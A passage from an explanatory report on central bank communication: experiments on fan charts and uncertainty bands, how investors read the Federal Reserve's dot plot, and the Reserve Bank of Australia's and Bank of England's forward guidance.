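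The researchers found no significant difference in anchoring between the two widths, and took this to mean that admitting uncertainty matters more than measuring it exactly. The two fans performed almost identically for large misses, but across all unlucky misses the wide fan saved 11 basis points and the narrow one saved nothing. A publisher would therefore have little reason to prefer the narrow fan.

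### Why earlier experiments disagree

The results of the best-known earlier experiment favoured a point projection without an uncertainty band. Rholes and Petersen ran it with 245 people in a laboratory at Simon Fraser University in Canada (*Should central banks communicate uncertainty in their projections?*, 2020, published in a journal in 2021). Each participant forecast inflation one and two periods ahead, over two sequences of 30 periods. Some saw no central bank projection, some saw a point projection, and some saw the same projection with a band around it that would contain inflation about 66% of the time.

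In the main version, participants played in groups of seven, and each group's median forecast fed into the next inflation figure through a standard economic model. If most of the group expected inflation to rise, it rose. Participants were therefore partly guessing what the others would guess, and a single published number makes it easy to settle on the same forecast.

The share of one-period-ahead forecasts within five basis points of the central bank's figure was 41% with a point projection, 34% when the band was added, and 15% with no projection. Forecast errors two periods ahead were about 3 basis points larger with the band than without it, so the loss of accuracy was small here too. Rholes and Petersen concluded that publishing uncertainty weakens a projection.

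Part of the disagreement with the 2026 paper, of which Ryan Rholes is also an author, is about what counts as success. Rholes and Petersen treat a forecast as showing trust in the bank if it nearly matches the bank's number, so a participant who took the band seriously and chose another figure inside it would count as a loss of credibility. They also list greater uncertainty as a drawback of the band. People expected their own one-period forecasts to be off by 17 basis points with the point projection and by 30 with the band. But by the researchers' calculation, a rational forecaster would have expected an error of 113. The band made people less confident and more realistic, which the 2026 paper counts as one of the fan's main benefits.

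Another difference is the size of the errors. The laboratory participants saw a result every period, and their forecasts were typically off by only 30 to 40 basis points. In the UK experiment, fan charts did little good on average and helped mostly after large errors in the wrong direction. So it isn't surprising that a laboratory economy with mostly small errors showed the drawbacks of a band without much of the benefit.

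A third study, on real inflation, found a different result. Kostyshyna and Petersen (2023), in *The Effects of Communicating Inflation Uncertainty on Household Expectations*, surveyed 5,000 Canadian households in April and May 2020. They gave random groups different facts, such as the Bank of Canada's inflation outlook with or without a 95% range, and asked households for their expectations before and after. They contacted the same households again six months later.

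At first, the outlook anchored expectations significantly better when it came with a range. McMahon and colleagues cite this study as evidence that point forecasts anchor better at first, but that fits only the part where the number came from professional forecasters. There, adding a range reduced anchoring on the midpoint by 6 percentage points.

The likely reason for the Canadian result is that households expected inflation of 7 to 8% when the actual rate was 1.9%. A range around 2% showed them that their own figure was well outside what the Bank thought plausible, and Kostyshyna and Petersen found that ranges worked especially well on people whose earlier beliefs lay outside them. The UK participants had just studied 12 years of data, so they started much closer to the forecast and had less to learn from the range around it.

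The benefit did not last for everyone. Six months later, the precise outlook was still lowering inflation expectations. The least educated people who had received ranges expected inflation about one percentage point higher than similar people who had received precise figures. For people with more education, ranges lowered expectations by about 1.2 points. These gaps are many times larger than any difference between fans and lines in the UK experiment, which lasted a single session and so could not test what people would remember.

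The same study also found a drawback to ranges. Among households that received the precise outlook, each extra point of expected inflation was associated with 5.3 points less planned growth in spending. Among those that received a range, this link initially disappeared. That matters to central banks, which try to influence spending through expectations, although the effect had not persisted by the follow-up survey. A later paper, *The Effect of Inflation Uncertainty on Household Expectations and Spending* (Kostyshyna and Petersen, 2024), reports that statistics with ranges increased spending by lowering expectations and reducing uncertainty. The evidence on spending is too unsettled to decide between the formats.

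| Study | Readers | Band | Effect at first | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McMahon and colleagues | About 800 UK adults, invented economy | 70% or 90% | Slightly weaker anchoring | Stronger anchoring after large unlucky misses |
| Rholes and Petersen | 245 laboratory participants, invented economy | About 66% | Fewer people adopted the bank's number | Not tested with a deliberate large miss |
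| Kostyshyna and Petersen | 5,000 Canadian households, real inflation | 95% | Stronger anchoring on the Bank's outlook | Worse for the least educated after six months |

All three studies measure whether people's expectations end up close to the central bank's number, which makes sense for an institution whose job includes steering expectations. A forecaster who only wants readers to understand a subject would care more about whether readers' own ranges are realistic, and the UK and laboratory experiments both support showing the band for that purpose.

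### Storm cones and trust in numbers

Some readers also misread the "cone of uncertainty" on US hurricane maps, which looks much like a fan chart. The cone shows where the centre of a storm may go, and it widens with time. Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017), in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, showed people hurricane forecasts drawn either as a cone or as a bundle of possible tracks. Some people took the cone's width as information about the size of the storm. A reader of a fan chart could make a similar mistake and conclude that inflation itself will become more erratic. None of the three inflation experiments tested for this.

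Publishers often worry that readers will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, mostly when the uncertainty was given in words instead of figures. McMahon and colleagues cite this work as suggesting that publishing uncertainty can promote trust. The experiments didn't find that, and are better evidence that a numerical range does little damage to trust. The UK experiment inferred credibility from how closely people followed the bank's forecasts, and didn't ask them about trust.

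### Do people look at all?

Every participant in the UK experiment had a chart on the screen, an explanation of it and a financial reason to study it. Outside an experiment, people have to look up a central bank's report or stop at the picture in a news story. The results show what people can do with a fan chart when they look at it, but not how many people look at one.

The limited evidence suggests that few households know even the central forecast. The Canadians in the 2020 survey thought the Bank of Canada was forecasting inflation of 6.9% a year ahead and had a target of 6.7%, when both figures were 2%. Kostyshyna and Petersen cite similar findings from the United States, where fewer than 20% of households knew the Fed's target and 40% thought it was 10% or higher. The Canadian answers come from the first weeks of the pandemic, when expectations had jumped, and neither survey asked about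 fan charts. Still, people who are wrong about the forecast by about five points are unlikely to have studied the range shown around it in a fan chart.

If households don't see the fan, it can't weaken their expectations at the start or protect the bank after a missed forecast. Most households will get the forecast from a journalist. The experts in the first part of the UK study, some of them financial journalists, read the fan much better than the public did, but a reporter who understands the bands may still print only the central forecast. Readers then see a point forecast, which half of the UK public took to mean there was little uncertainty.

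## Do investors read the Federal Reserve's dots as forecasts or as promises?

Investors trade on the Fed's dot plot within minutes of its release, and their trades mostly suggest that they read the dots as forecasts rather than promises. When the dots surprise investors, market rates move that day by only about a fifth of the surprise. A separate problem appears weeks later, when forecasters stay too close to dots that events have made outdated.

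### What a dot means

The Fed has published the dot plot since January 2012, as part of its quarterly Summary of Economic Projections (SEP). The seven governors in Washington and the presidents of the 12 regional Reserve Banks submit the dots.

The Fed asks each policymaker to assume "appropriate" monetary policy, meaning the policy they think would best achieve stable prices and high employment. So a dot shows where one person thinks the rate should be if the economy develops as they expect. A policymaker who wants three rate rises, but expects colleagues to vote for only one, should mark three. Anyone who wants to know what the committee will do has to infer it from up to 19 such opinions, seven of them from people without a vote.

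The median may not match any policymaker's opinion. In June 2026, by Saphir's count, one policymaker wanted a cut by the end of the year, eight wanted to stay in the existing range of 3.5 to 3.75%, three wanted one quarter-point rise and six wanted more. With 18 dots, the median is halfway between the ninth, at 3.625% (the middle of the existing range), and the tenth, at 3.875%. The median was therefore 3.75%, where nobody had put a dot.

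Combining the medians for different variables is riskier still. Suppose a committee has three members:

| Policymaker | Inflation forecast | Appropriate policy rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 4% |
| B | 3% | 3% |
| C | 4% | 5% |
| Median | 3% | 4% |

B, the only member who expects 3% inflation, wants a rate of 3%, but a reader of the medians would conclude that this committee responds to 3% inflation with a 4% rate.

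Readers of the real SEP cannot check for this, because the Fed doesn't show which inflation forecast goes with which dot. In *Warsh's Communications Dilemma* (2026), a post on their blog Money and Banking, the economists Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz explain that a high dot may come from someone who expects more inflation or stronger growth. It may also come from someone who would respond more forcefully to the same outlook, or who thinks the neutral rate, which neither stimulates nor slows the economy, is higher. The Fed already collects the linked forecasts, but it publishes them only after five years and reveals the names after ten.

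In 2019 Cecchetti and Schoenholtz tried to work around this. In Money and Banking's *Dot-ology*, they took the medians from 32 editions of the SEP, treated them as the forecasts of one policymaker, and fitted a simple rule:

- i = r* + p + a(p − p*) − b(u − u*)

Here i is the policy rate, r* is the neutral rate after inflation, p is inflation, p* is the inflation target, u is unemployment and u* is its normal level. The coefficients a and b measure how strongly the policymaker responds to inflation and unemployment. The estimated policy rate was about 2¼ points higher for each extra point of inflation. That is a useful summary of the medians, but as the invented committee shows, it may not describe how any real committee member thinks.

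### How wrong the dots have been

In September 2021 the median dot for the end of 2022 was 0.3%. By December it had risen to 0.9%, according to investingLive's *FOMC dot plot and central tendencies from December 2021* (2021). The Fed ended 2022 with a range of 4.25 to 4.5%, so the December median was about 3.5 percentage points too low just a year ahead. That error was larger than the uncertainty bands Reifschneider and Tulip calculated from past errors, which reached only 2¾ points for short-term interest rates even at the longest horizon.

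The policymakers had underestimated inflation. Core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, rose from 1.4% in December 2020 to 3.5% by the middle of 2021. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz show that the median projection rose after it, with a lag, at meeting after meeting. The Fed did not raise rates until March 2022. Its inflation projections for 2022 and 2023 were then too high. As with the Bank of England's errors after 2007, several in a row were in the same direction, which suggests that policymakers were slow to change their minds.

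Cecchetti and Schoenholtz also blame the Fed's response. They contrast its delay in 2021 with its speed when the pandemic destroyed jobs in 2020, and conclude that it tolerated rising inflation more readily than falling employment. If so, better inflation forecasts alone would not have made the dots accurate.

In earlier years inflation had been lower than expected. The San Francisco Fed's *Examining the Performance of FOMC Inflation Forecasts* (2024) notes that it stayed mostly below 2% from 2012 to 2020, although interest rates were very low for much of that period. Investors who took a series of higher dots as a promise of higher rates would have had little reason to expect the Fed to keep that promise.

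But the dots have been more accurate than most of the alternatives. In *Anchored to the Dot Plot*, a Federal Reserve Board working paper, Engstrom (2026) compared them with surveys of private forecasters, statistical models that extrapolate from past data, and several measures of market expectations. The dots had smaller errors at many horizons. Investors therefore have good reason to give them some weight, but it is hard to know how much.

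### What markets do on the day

Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago measured how much weight investors give the dots, in the Chicago Fed's *How Do Market Expectations React to the FOMC Dot Plot?* (2026). They used releases from September 2015 to June 2026 and worked in three steps:

1. They took what investors expected the median dots to be, from a survey that the New York Fed runs before each release.
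2. They subtracted this from the actual medians to get the surprise.
3. They measured how far the market's expected policy rate for the same date moved that day, using contracts that let investors trade a fixed interest rate for the average overnight rate.

They then estimated β in this equation, along with a correction for anything that had moved the market between the survey and the release:

- change in market rate = α + β × surprise in the median dot

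If a dot came in 25 basis points higher than expected, the market rate would rise by 25 basis points if investors took the dots as firm commitments, and would not move if they ignored them. The estimated rise was about 5 basis points, or a fifth of the surprise. Measuring the move in a 30-minute window around the release gave almost the same answer, so the chair's press conference is unlikely to explain the result. The response to a 25-point surprise was largest for dots at the end of the following year, at about 8 or 9 basis points. For the furthest year, the response was so small that it could be due to chance.

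An estimate of 0.2 rules out the idea that the whole market takes the dots for a binding promise, but it doesn't quite settle whether investors read them as a forecast or a promise. If investors thought the Fed had made a promise but gave it only a one-in-five chance of keeping it, the market would also move by 5 basis points. The researchers say only that the result is consistent with investors seeing the dots as an uncertain, conditional forecast.

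Their second test is more informative about what investors learn from the dots. A high dot could simply mean that policymakers expect a stronger economy, so the researchers added the surprises in the SEP's growth and inflation projections to the equation. The estimate for the dots stayed at about 0.2. They conclude that much of the news in the dots concerns how the Fed would respond to a given economy. That seems plausible, but the median growth and inflation projections only roughly summarize policymakers' outlook, so some of the news in the dots could still be about the economy.

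The researchers also found that investors discounted the median about as much when the dots were widely scattered as when they were close together. In McMahon and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, many members of the UK public took a tight cluster of dots as a sign that the outcome was fairly certain.

Five basis points is an average, and some releases cause much bigger moves. Claudia Sahm, a former Fed economist, describes one in *Fed's Summary of Economic Projections isn't living up to its promises*. In December 2024, the Fed cut its rate but projected higher inflation and fewer further cuts. US share prices fell and government bond yields rose by about 10 basis points. Sahm wrote that people came looking for clarity and "got even more uncertainty". Investors would also react sharply to a large change in a forecast they respected, so the reaction does not show that they had taken the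 earlier dots as a promise.

Over the following months, investors' expectations move toward the dots. The Chicago researchers estimated what happens after a surprise of 25 basis points in the median dot for two years ahead. The market's expected rate is 5 basis points higher at first and about 18 higher within two quarters. The policy rate also ends up about 18 basis points higher than it would have been. A well-informed investor would therefore have moved 18 at once, so those who ignored most of the surprise on the day were too sceptical. The estimate is imprecise, with a 90% range about 40 basis points wide, but it suggests that the dots deserve more attention on release day than they get.

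### When the dots go stale

Engstrom looked at the weeks between releases, when inflation and employment figures keep arriving but the dots do not change. His test compares two quantities:

- the gap, which is the current private forecast minus the last published SEP projection
- the error, which is the actual rate minus the private forecast

If forecasters use all the news, the gap between their forecast and the last median dot should not predict their error, which is the actual rate minus the forecast. Suppose the last median dot was 3.5%, and news since then points to 4.5%, the rate that the Fed goes on to set. A forecaster who gives the news 70% of the weight and the old dot 30% will forecast 4.2%, so the gap is 0.7 points and the error is 0.3. If the news had pointed to 2.5% and the Fed had set that rate, the forecast would be 2.8%, the gap −0.7 and the error −0.3. A forecaster who gives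 weight to an old dot therefore makes errors in the same direction as the gap. In this simple case, with a weight w on the old dot, the error is w/(1 − w) times the gap.

According to a summary by Ahmad, Loa and colleagues (2026) in *Hutchins Roundup*, Engstrom found that when private forecasts rose above the last SEP projection, the actual rate tended to come in higher still, and when they fell below it, the actual rate tended to come in lower still. The pattern was clear in surveys of forecasters and weaker in market rates. It remained after he allowed for the state of the economy and for the extra return that investors demand for risk.

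Engstrom illustrates the problem with the Fed's December 2021 Summary of Economic Projections (SEP). By early 2022, inflation figures and the Fed's own remarks pointed to much faster rate rises. Forecasters and markets moved away from the December dots only gradually, even though this newer evidence had made the dots out of date.

It is harder to tell whether the dots cause this slowness. Forecasters were already slow before 2012, and their errors tended to follow their own past revisions. Engstrom finds that the dots predict errors even after accounting for this habit. But a slow forecaster will stay close to last quarter's dot without looking at it, because both reflect last quarter's information. There have also been only a few cycles of rate rises and cuts since 2012. The evidence supports little more than Engstrom's description of the pattern as "potentially consistent with" anchoring.

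Engstrom's result seems to conflict with the Chicago researchers' estimates. They found that market rates drift towards the dots, while he found that forecasts that have moved away from the dots should have moved further. Timing may explain the difference, if people give new dots too little weight and old dots too much. On release day, a dot contains news about how policymakers think, which investors are slow to absorb. Two months later, it is missing the economic news since its release, which forecasters are also slow to absorb. Neither set of results tests this explanation directly, and the surveys in Engstrom's strongest result may behave differently from the markets that the Chicago researchers studied.

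Publishing the dots more often would keep them more current, but Engstrom warns that extra updates could add noise or make markets too confident about future policy.

### Promise, forecast or lazy anchor

There are three ways to read a dot, and each would leave a different trace in the data.

| Reading | On release day | When the economy changes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Market rates move by the whole surprise | Investors expect the Fed to keep to the dots | Market rates move by about a fifth |
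| Forecast | Market rates move part of the way | Investors revise at once, and their errors follow no pattern | Fits release days, although investors seem to discount the dots too much |
| Lazy anchor | Any size of move is possible | Forecasters revise in the right direction but too little | Fits surveys, and market rates less well |

Fed officials have mainly tried to stop people from reading the dots as promises. In March 2014, Janet Yellen, then the chair, told reporters not to look to the dots as the committee's main way of communicating policy to the public. The Fed has said for years that the projections are neither a plan nor a decision. In June 2026, Warsh said his colleagues had submitted theirs "with pencils", the kind with big erasers. Many of the projections did change. In June, only six of the 18 dots for the end of 2026 implied a rate of about 4.1% or more; in September, 16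 did.

Investors seem to understand the disclaimers that the dots are not promises, since the market reacts only modestly on release days. But forecasters who understand this can still lazily use a dot as their starting point, because it is an official number, is usually more accurate than the alternatives, and won't be replaced for weeks.

Jon Hilsenrath, a visiting scholar at Duke University, argues that investors easily take the dots for a commitment late in the year, and that officials tend to bunch their decisions into the last few months. The March and September dots both refer to the end of the same year, but the September dots come out only about three months before it. His argument is part of a proposal reported by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *美联储审视点阵图，学者建议改用12个月滚动预测* (2026).

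Two other sources show how much the shrinking horizon matters. The Chicago researchers found that the December dots for the end of the current year never surprised anyone, because they look only two weeks ahead. The San Francisco Fed's *The Evolution of Disagreement in the Dot Plot* (2023) measures the dots' average distance from the median and adjusts it for the season, because policymakers' projections converge as the year runs out. Despite the disclaimer, a policymaker's forecast of his or her own next vote is close to a plan.

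Hilsenrath's evidence on officials is weaker. He counted 39 major turning points in Fed policy since 2007, when it began to publish projections every quarter, and found about two thirds in the last few months of the year. If that means September to December, when the Fed usually holds three of its eight meetings, an even spread would put about 15 there, compared with the 26 or so he counted. But the dots can't explain all of the excess, because his count starts five years before the first dot plot, and a crisis may break out in the autumn for reasons unrelated to projections.

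### A chair without a dot

Warsh thinks the dots bind the people who submit them. He told senators in April 2026 that he did not believe in forward guidance or in previewing future decisions. At his first meeting, in June, he encouraged his colleagues to submit projections as usual but gave none himself, in keeping with his views on the SEP "at least as it is currently structured", which leaves open whether he would submit projections to a redesigned version. According to Saphir's *Fed chief Warsh appears to forgo a 'dot' indicating his rate-path view*, the only earlier holdout was James Bullard, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, who gave near-term projections but declined to estimate the longer-run rate.

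In June Warsh also set up a task force on communications, one of five he created to review the Fed's work. The Fed's official page, *Communications* (2026), lists the task force's leaders as Peter Fisher of the University of Washington; Arminio Fraga, a former president of Brazil's central bank; and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England. King was the Bank's chief economist when it published its first fan chart. The task force is to review how the Fed conveys its decisions "amid uncertainty". Its work includes forward guidance and the SEP, according to Cato Institute's *Make the Fed's Report to Congress Worth Reading*. Warsh said in June that he "wouldn't be surprised" to have a new framework by the end of the year. The review was still open at the end of November.

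The committee has taken forward guidance out of its statements. Instead of a likely path for rates, Warsh set out a standard at the Jackson Hole policy symposium in August. The Fed would act unless it was confident that underlying inflation was moving towards 2% "clearly and at sufficient speed". He called this a commitment to "a monetary policy discipline, not to a decision", and he cited the standard in September when the Fed raised its rate. Investors can see from it what he looks at, but without numbers they can't work out how far he would raise rates in response.

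The Fed kept publishing the dots. Hürriyet Daily News' *Fed signals another rate rise as inflation persists* (2026) reported that the September medians showed one more rate rise in 2026 and no change in 2027, and that policymakers now expected inflation to return to 2% in 2029, a year later than before. Richter quotes Warsh as saying the same day, when asked about guidance, "I'm not in the forward guidance business."

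His silence seems to have made the dots more important. Investment Officer's *Who are Fed watchers actually watching now* (2026) reports that forecasters are turning to other policymakers for clues, and that veteran Fed watchers think the dot plot matters more than ever. If Engstrom is right about stale dots, there is a risk that investors with fewer other signals will rely more on the last set of projections.

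Investors have other sources, though. In November the minutes of the October meeting showed that nearly all officials expected a quarter-point rise in December, and WFTV's *Fed minutes* (2026), an Associated Press report, gave the market's odds of that rise as nearly 95%. The September median implied the same rise. Saying less has caused friction inside the Fed, however, and at least one policymaker thinks it may require larger rate changes. Christopher Waller, a governor, argued for a half-point rise partly because, without more communication, markets would not know whether a quarter-point rise in December would lead to another in January.

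The Fed will also vote on rates at fewer meetings. *US Fed To Reduce Rate-Setting Meetings From 2027* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that one meeting in 2027 and two in 2028 will have no vote, and that Warsh wants to use them for longer-term strategy. Kelty's *Silence by Trump's Fed chief risks rattling markets* summarises remarks that two former Fed officials made to the *New York Times*. William English, a former head of the monetary affairs division, objects that communication matters more when decisions are further apart. Donald Kohn, a former vice chair, adds that markets cannot adjust in advance to worries that the Fed never voices.

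### Link the dots, name them or drop them

Cecchetti and Schoenholtz's main proposal is that the Fed publish a matrix setting each policymaker's rate path beside the same person's forecasts for inflation, unemployment and growth, so that readers can see what each dot depends on. For example, if two policymakers both mark 4%, but one expects 2% inflation and the other 3%, today's chart shows two identical dots. With the matrix, readers would know that if inflation comes in at 3%, the first policymaker may want a higher rate, while the second has less reason to change.

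Publishing the matrix would also help with lazy anchoring, because readers could adjust an outdated dot for news instead of waiting for the next release. It also fits the Chicago finding that the dots move markets largely by revealing how policymakers would respond. The matrix would still be hard to use, with 19 sets of forecasts for several years, and most readers would probably keep quoting the median.

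They also want the Fed to put each official's name on their dot, so that the public and Congress can see whose forecasts have held up. In Money and Banking's *The Fed's Five Task Forces*, they predict that the committee will resist this "most fiercely". It has reason to, because President Trump has called for rates of 1% or less and has tried to fire Lisa Cook, a governor who voted for a higher rate in October. Names on the dots would show him which rate each official favors. They could also worsen the problem Warsh complains about, since officials who already cling to their forecasts would have a personal record to defend.

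Linking each person's projections anonymously would avoid most of these problems. Ellen Meade of Duke University and Julia Coronado of the research firm Macropolicy Perspectives both suggested this in a Brookings survey, reported in *Federal Reserve Communications* (Ahmad and Wessel 2026). The survey ran from 23 March to 10 April, before Warsh took over. Mike Fratantoni of the Mortgage Bankers Association wanted names. Eric Swanson of the University of California, Irvine, wanted an SEP after every meeting, which would address staleness directly. Peter Ireland of Boston College and David Wilcox of the Peterson Institute saw little need for change. Only 52 of the 291 academics and private-sector economists surveyed replied, so the survey is better as a source of ideas than as a measure of opinion.

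Two other proposals change who makes the forecast. Ben Bernanke proposes that the Fed's staff publish a single consistent forecast, with scenarios showing how policy might respond if the economy took another course. He would keep the individual projections, at least at first. Michael Bordo, Andrew Levin and Mickey Levy would have the committee itself draw up the scenarios. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz favour adding scenarios, because the matrix shows only how policymakers respond to small changes around their current outlook. But they don't want a staff forecast at the centre, because no policymaker would have to answer for its mistakes.

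Hilsenrath would keep the projections but have each one extend 12 months ahead, so a March projection would run to the following March. That would stop the dots from turning into a plan as December approaches, but they could still become outdated between releases.

The main argument against dropping the dots is accountability. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz point out that people can see today that the Fed failed to foresee the inflation of 2021 only because it published its projections. Jerome Powell, Warsh's predecessor, defended the dot plot at his last press conference by saying "you can't beat something with nothing". Neither argument addresses Warsh's worry that officials hold on to published forecasts for too long. He could test this before dropping the dots, because the linked and named forecasts from earlier years are already public and would show which officials changed their minds late.

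## When does conditional guidance become a promise in the public's eyes?

Investors mostly treat the Fed's dots as forecasts, but many Australians took their central bank's guidance on interest rates as a promise. During 2021 the Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) repeatedly said that it did not expect to raise its policy rate before 2024. It raised the rate in May 2022. Later that year, the bank admitted "considerable reputational damage" in its *Review of the RBA's Approach to Forward Guidance*.

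### How a condition acquired a date

In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the RBA's board cut its policy rate, the cash rate, to 0.25%. That was about as low as the board thought it could go, so it added guidance to hold down longer-term rates. At first this guidance depended only on economic conditions. Over the next year the board changed the conditions and added a time frame.

| Date | Condition for a rise | Timing |
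|---|---|---|
| 19 March 2020 | Progress towards full employment, and confidence that inflation will be "sustainably" within the 2 to 3% target band | None in the statement. In a speech, the governor, Philip Lowe, expected no change for "some years, but not forever" |
| 15 October 2020 (speech) | Actual inflation to count for more than forecast inflation | No rise expected "for at least three years" |
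| 3 November 2020 | Actual inflation sustainably in the band, which would need "materially higher" wage growth | The board "is not expecting" a rise "for at least three years" |
| 2 February 2021 | Same | The board does not expect the conditions to be met "until 2024 at the earliest" |
| 10 March 2021 (speech) | Wage growth would probably have to be "sustainably above 3 per cent" | Condition "unlikely to be met before 2024" |
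| 4 May 2021 | A labour market tight enough to produce that higher wage growth | "Unlikely to be until 2024 at the earliest" |
| 6 July 2021 | Same | In the bank's "central scenario", not before 2024 |
| 2 November 2021 | Inflation still the test | The board is "prepared to be patient" |

The board always used "will not" for the condition, that inflation must be sustainably in the band before it raises the rate. It used the softer "does not expect" for the date, 2024. In the terms introduced earlier, the first statement is close to an Odyssean commitment and the second is a Delphic forecast. But a listener who remembers "will not" from the first and "2024" from the second ends up with "the RBA will not raise rates until 2024", which the board never said.

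The small edit in February 2021 made the guidance easier to remember and check. It replaced "at least three years", which moves forward each time someone repeats it, with a fixed year, "2024". Both phrases allow for a later rise if the economy disappoints, but the board did not say publicly what it would do if the economy did better than expected.

### The bond target behind the date

From March 2020 the RBA also targeted the interest rate, or yield, on three-year government bonds. The target was 0.25% at first and 0.1% from November 2020, when the policy rate was also 0.1%.

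A three-year yield is roughly the average of the policy rates that investors expect over those three years. If they expect 0.1% for two years and 1.1% in the third, the yield should be about 0.43%. Anyone holding a bond priced to yield 0.1% would then want to sell it, and the RBA would be the obvious buyer. So the target was cheap to defend only while investors believed that the policy rate would not change. If the board had announced that a rise in 2023 was likely, it would have undermined its own target.

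The target bond matured in April 2024. The RBA concluded that the guidance and the yield target reinforced each other, and that shortening or removing the date in the guidance would have seriously damaged the target's credibility, although it says that supporting the target was not its main reason for the wording. A third measure also suggested a 2024 date: the bank was offering commercial banks cheap three-year loans, the last of which ran to June 2024.

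When the outlook improved, the board therefore could not simply reword its guidance. In July 2021 it chose not to move the target to a bond maturing in November 2024. It dropped the target in November, after inflation came in higher than expected and the yield on the April 2024 bond rose above the target. Lowe then said it was "still entirely possible" that the rate would not change until 2024, but that an earlier rise might be appropriate. Six months later the board raised the rate by a quarter of a point, and in June 2022 by another half a point.

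Other central banks that used dates had less trouble moving away from them. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand committed in March 2020 to hold its rate for at least a year, then tied its guidance to economic conditions, so its promise expired before inflation became a problem. The Bank of Canada tied its rate to economic conditions and added in October 2020 that it did not expect them to be met until sometime in 2023. By April 2021 it had moved the expected date to the second half of 2022. It raised its rate even earlier, in March 2022, but it had no bond target to stop it from revising the date along the way.

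### What Australians heard

The RBA found that the date had "dominated" the message about conditions. Repeating "2024" fixed the year firmly in people's minds. Many understood it as a promise, and when the rate rose before then, they thought the bank had broken it. Investors were less trusting, and had already begun to price in some chance of an earlier rise around February 2021, when the board adopted the 2024 wording.

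The bank's leaders tried to correct the impression. When a journalist asked Lowe in February 2021 whether his "pledge" was too good to be true, he answered, "I haven't pledged anything." In May his deputy, Guy Debelle, said the state of the economy would decide the matter, "not the calendar". These corrections seem to have made little difference.

One reason may be that the conditions were hard to understand. The board did not say exactly what "sustainably" meant, and when Lowe tried to explain it with a figure for wage growth, many commentators concluded that the bank had a wages target. To understand a condition about inflation, people also need to know how interest rates and inflation are connected. In a survey of 9,000 Australians between early 2025 and early 2026, reported in *Listening to Australians* (Harden, Rickards and Wright, 2026), only 25% knew that higher interest rates lead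 to lower inflation, and more than half thought they lead to higher inflation. To someone who believes that, it makes no sense for a bank to wait for more inflation before raising rates, but a stated year is still easy to understand.

Even specialists confused the parts of the policy. MNI's *RBA Took 'Considerable' Hit to Reputation*, a financial news report, attributed the damage to the bank abandoning its bond yield target, while the review attributes it to the guidance on the policy rate. Households with mortgages were probably no better at telling the two apart.

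According to the bank's own account, the board had considered describing the uncertainty more fully, but worried that this might "muddy" the message that it would support the economy, and so weaken the policy. It wanted people to feel sure that rates would stay low, and they did, so it is a little unfair to blame the result entirely on misinterpretation.

The size of the damage is uncertain. Schembri and Globerman (2024), in *Central Bank Forward Guidance*, a study for Canada's Fraser Institute, mention claims that the guidance was why Lowe did not get a second term as governor, but they do not test them. In February 2026 Australians gave the RBA an average trust score of 5.5 out of 10, about the same as a year earlier. The survey began in 2025, so there is no score from before the broken "promise" to compare. The review relies on the bank's reading of media and market commentary and does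 not include a survey of what ordinary people thought they had heard.

### What the bank changed

The RBA now prefers short-term, qualitative guidance, such as "we expect to raise rates further in the months ahead", and sometimes gives none. It aims to talk directly about inflation and unemployment instead of what drives them, such as wages. It publishes forecasts and the main risks to them, and leaves the public and markets to work out what these imply for interest rates. It decided against publishing a forecast of its own policy rate.

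The board has not ruled out strong guidance if rates fall to their floor again. It would prefer to tie that guidance to conditions rather than dates, and would keep any time frame short. It would also first consider other ways the economy might turn out, including better than expected.

The bank still claims that the pandemic guidance did some good. On the day of the March 2020 announcement, the three-year government bond yield fell by 24 basis points to 0.34%. Mortgages with rates fixed for a few years became cheaper than variable-rate ones for the first time. The bank also thinks the guidance supported confidence and insured the economy against a much worse slump.

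This seems right for the package as a whole, but the bank acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of the guidance from that of the bond target, the rate cut and the cheap loans. The guidance in the March statement also had no date. So the fall in yields that day is fairly good evidence for acting forcefully, but it shows very little about what the board gained by adding "2024" eleven months later.

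The RBA suggests in hindsight that it could have simply said it would not raise the rate until inflation was within the 2 to 3% band. It correctly points out that this would not have obliged the board to raise the rate as soon as inflation got there. But the Bank of England used the same form of guidance in 2013, and many people understood it as an obligation anyway.

### Britain's threshold

In August 2013, a month after Mark Carney became governor, the Bank of England said it did not intend to raise its policy rate from 0.5% at least until unemployment had fallen to 7%. Unemployment was then 7.8%. The guidance would lapse early if any of three escape clauses, which the Bank called knockouts, came into play. The Bank of England's *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Committee Meeting* (2013) set them out:

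- The committee thought it more likely than not that inflation 18 to 24 months ahead would be at least 2.5%, half a point above target.
- People's expectations of inflation over the medium term were no longer well anchored.
- The Bank's Financial Policy Committee judged that low rates posed a significant threat to financial stability.

The Bank expected the guidance to last for about three years. According to City A.M.'s *Bank of England upgrades growth forecast*, the Bank's August forecast had unemployment above 7% until the summer of 2016. In November it put the chance of unemployment reaching 7% by the end of 2014 at two in five. Unemployment fell below 7% in February 2014, about six months after the announcement, and the guidance no longer applied.

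Carney had chosen unemployment because people understand it and trust the figures, and because nobody knew whether productivity, the amount each worker produces, would recover from the financial crisis. If it recovered, firms could expand without much hiring, unemployment would fall slowly, and the Bank could safely keep rates low for longer. Otherwise, unemployment would fall quickly and the committee would reconsider sooner. The Bank of England's *Inflation Report May 2014* (2014) describes rapid growth in employment and barely any pickup in productivity. The threshold had therefore worked as Carney intended, by bringing the decision forward when the forecast proved wrong, which a fixed date could not have done.

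The committee had said only that it would not raise rates before unemployment fell to 7%, not that it would raise them at that point. The Bank had set this threshold about half a point above its estimate of the equilibrium unemployment rate, according to Central Banking's *Turning forward guidance into 20:20 vision*. Unemployment below the equilibrium rate tends to push inflation up, so at 7% the economy would still have had room to grow. The committee kept the rate at 0.5% in 2014, cut it in 2016 and first raised it in November 2017.

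Yet shorter versions of the guidance appeared on the day of the announcement. *Carney's forward guidance* (2013), a note from the economics consultancy Cebr, said the Bank would consider a rate rise "once" unemployment reached the threshold. International Business Times UK made the link in its headline, *Bank Of England Ties Rates Rises To Unemployment*. City A.M.'s headline, *Bank of England rates unlikely to increase until second half of 2016*, used the Bank's unemployment forecast to turn the condition into a date.

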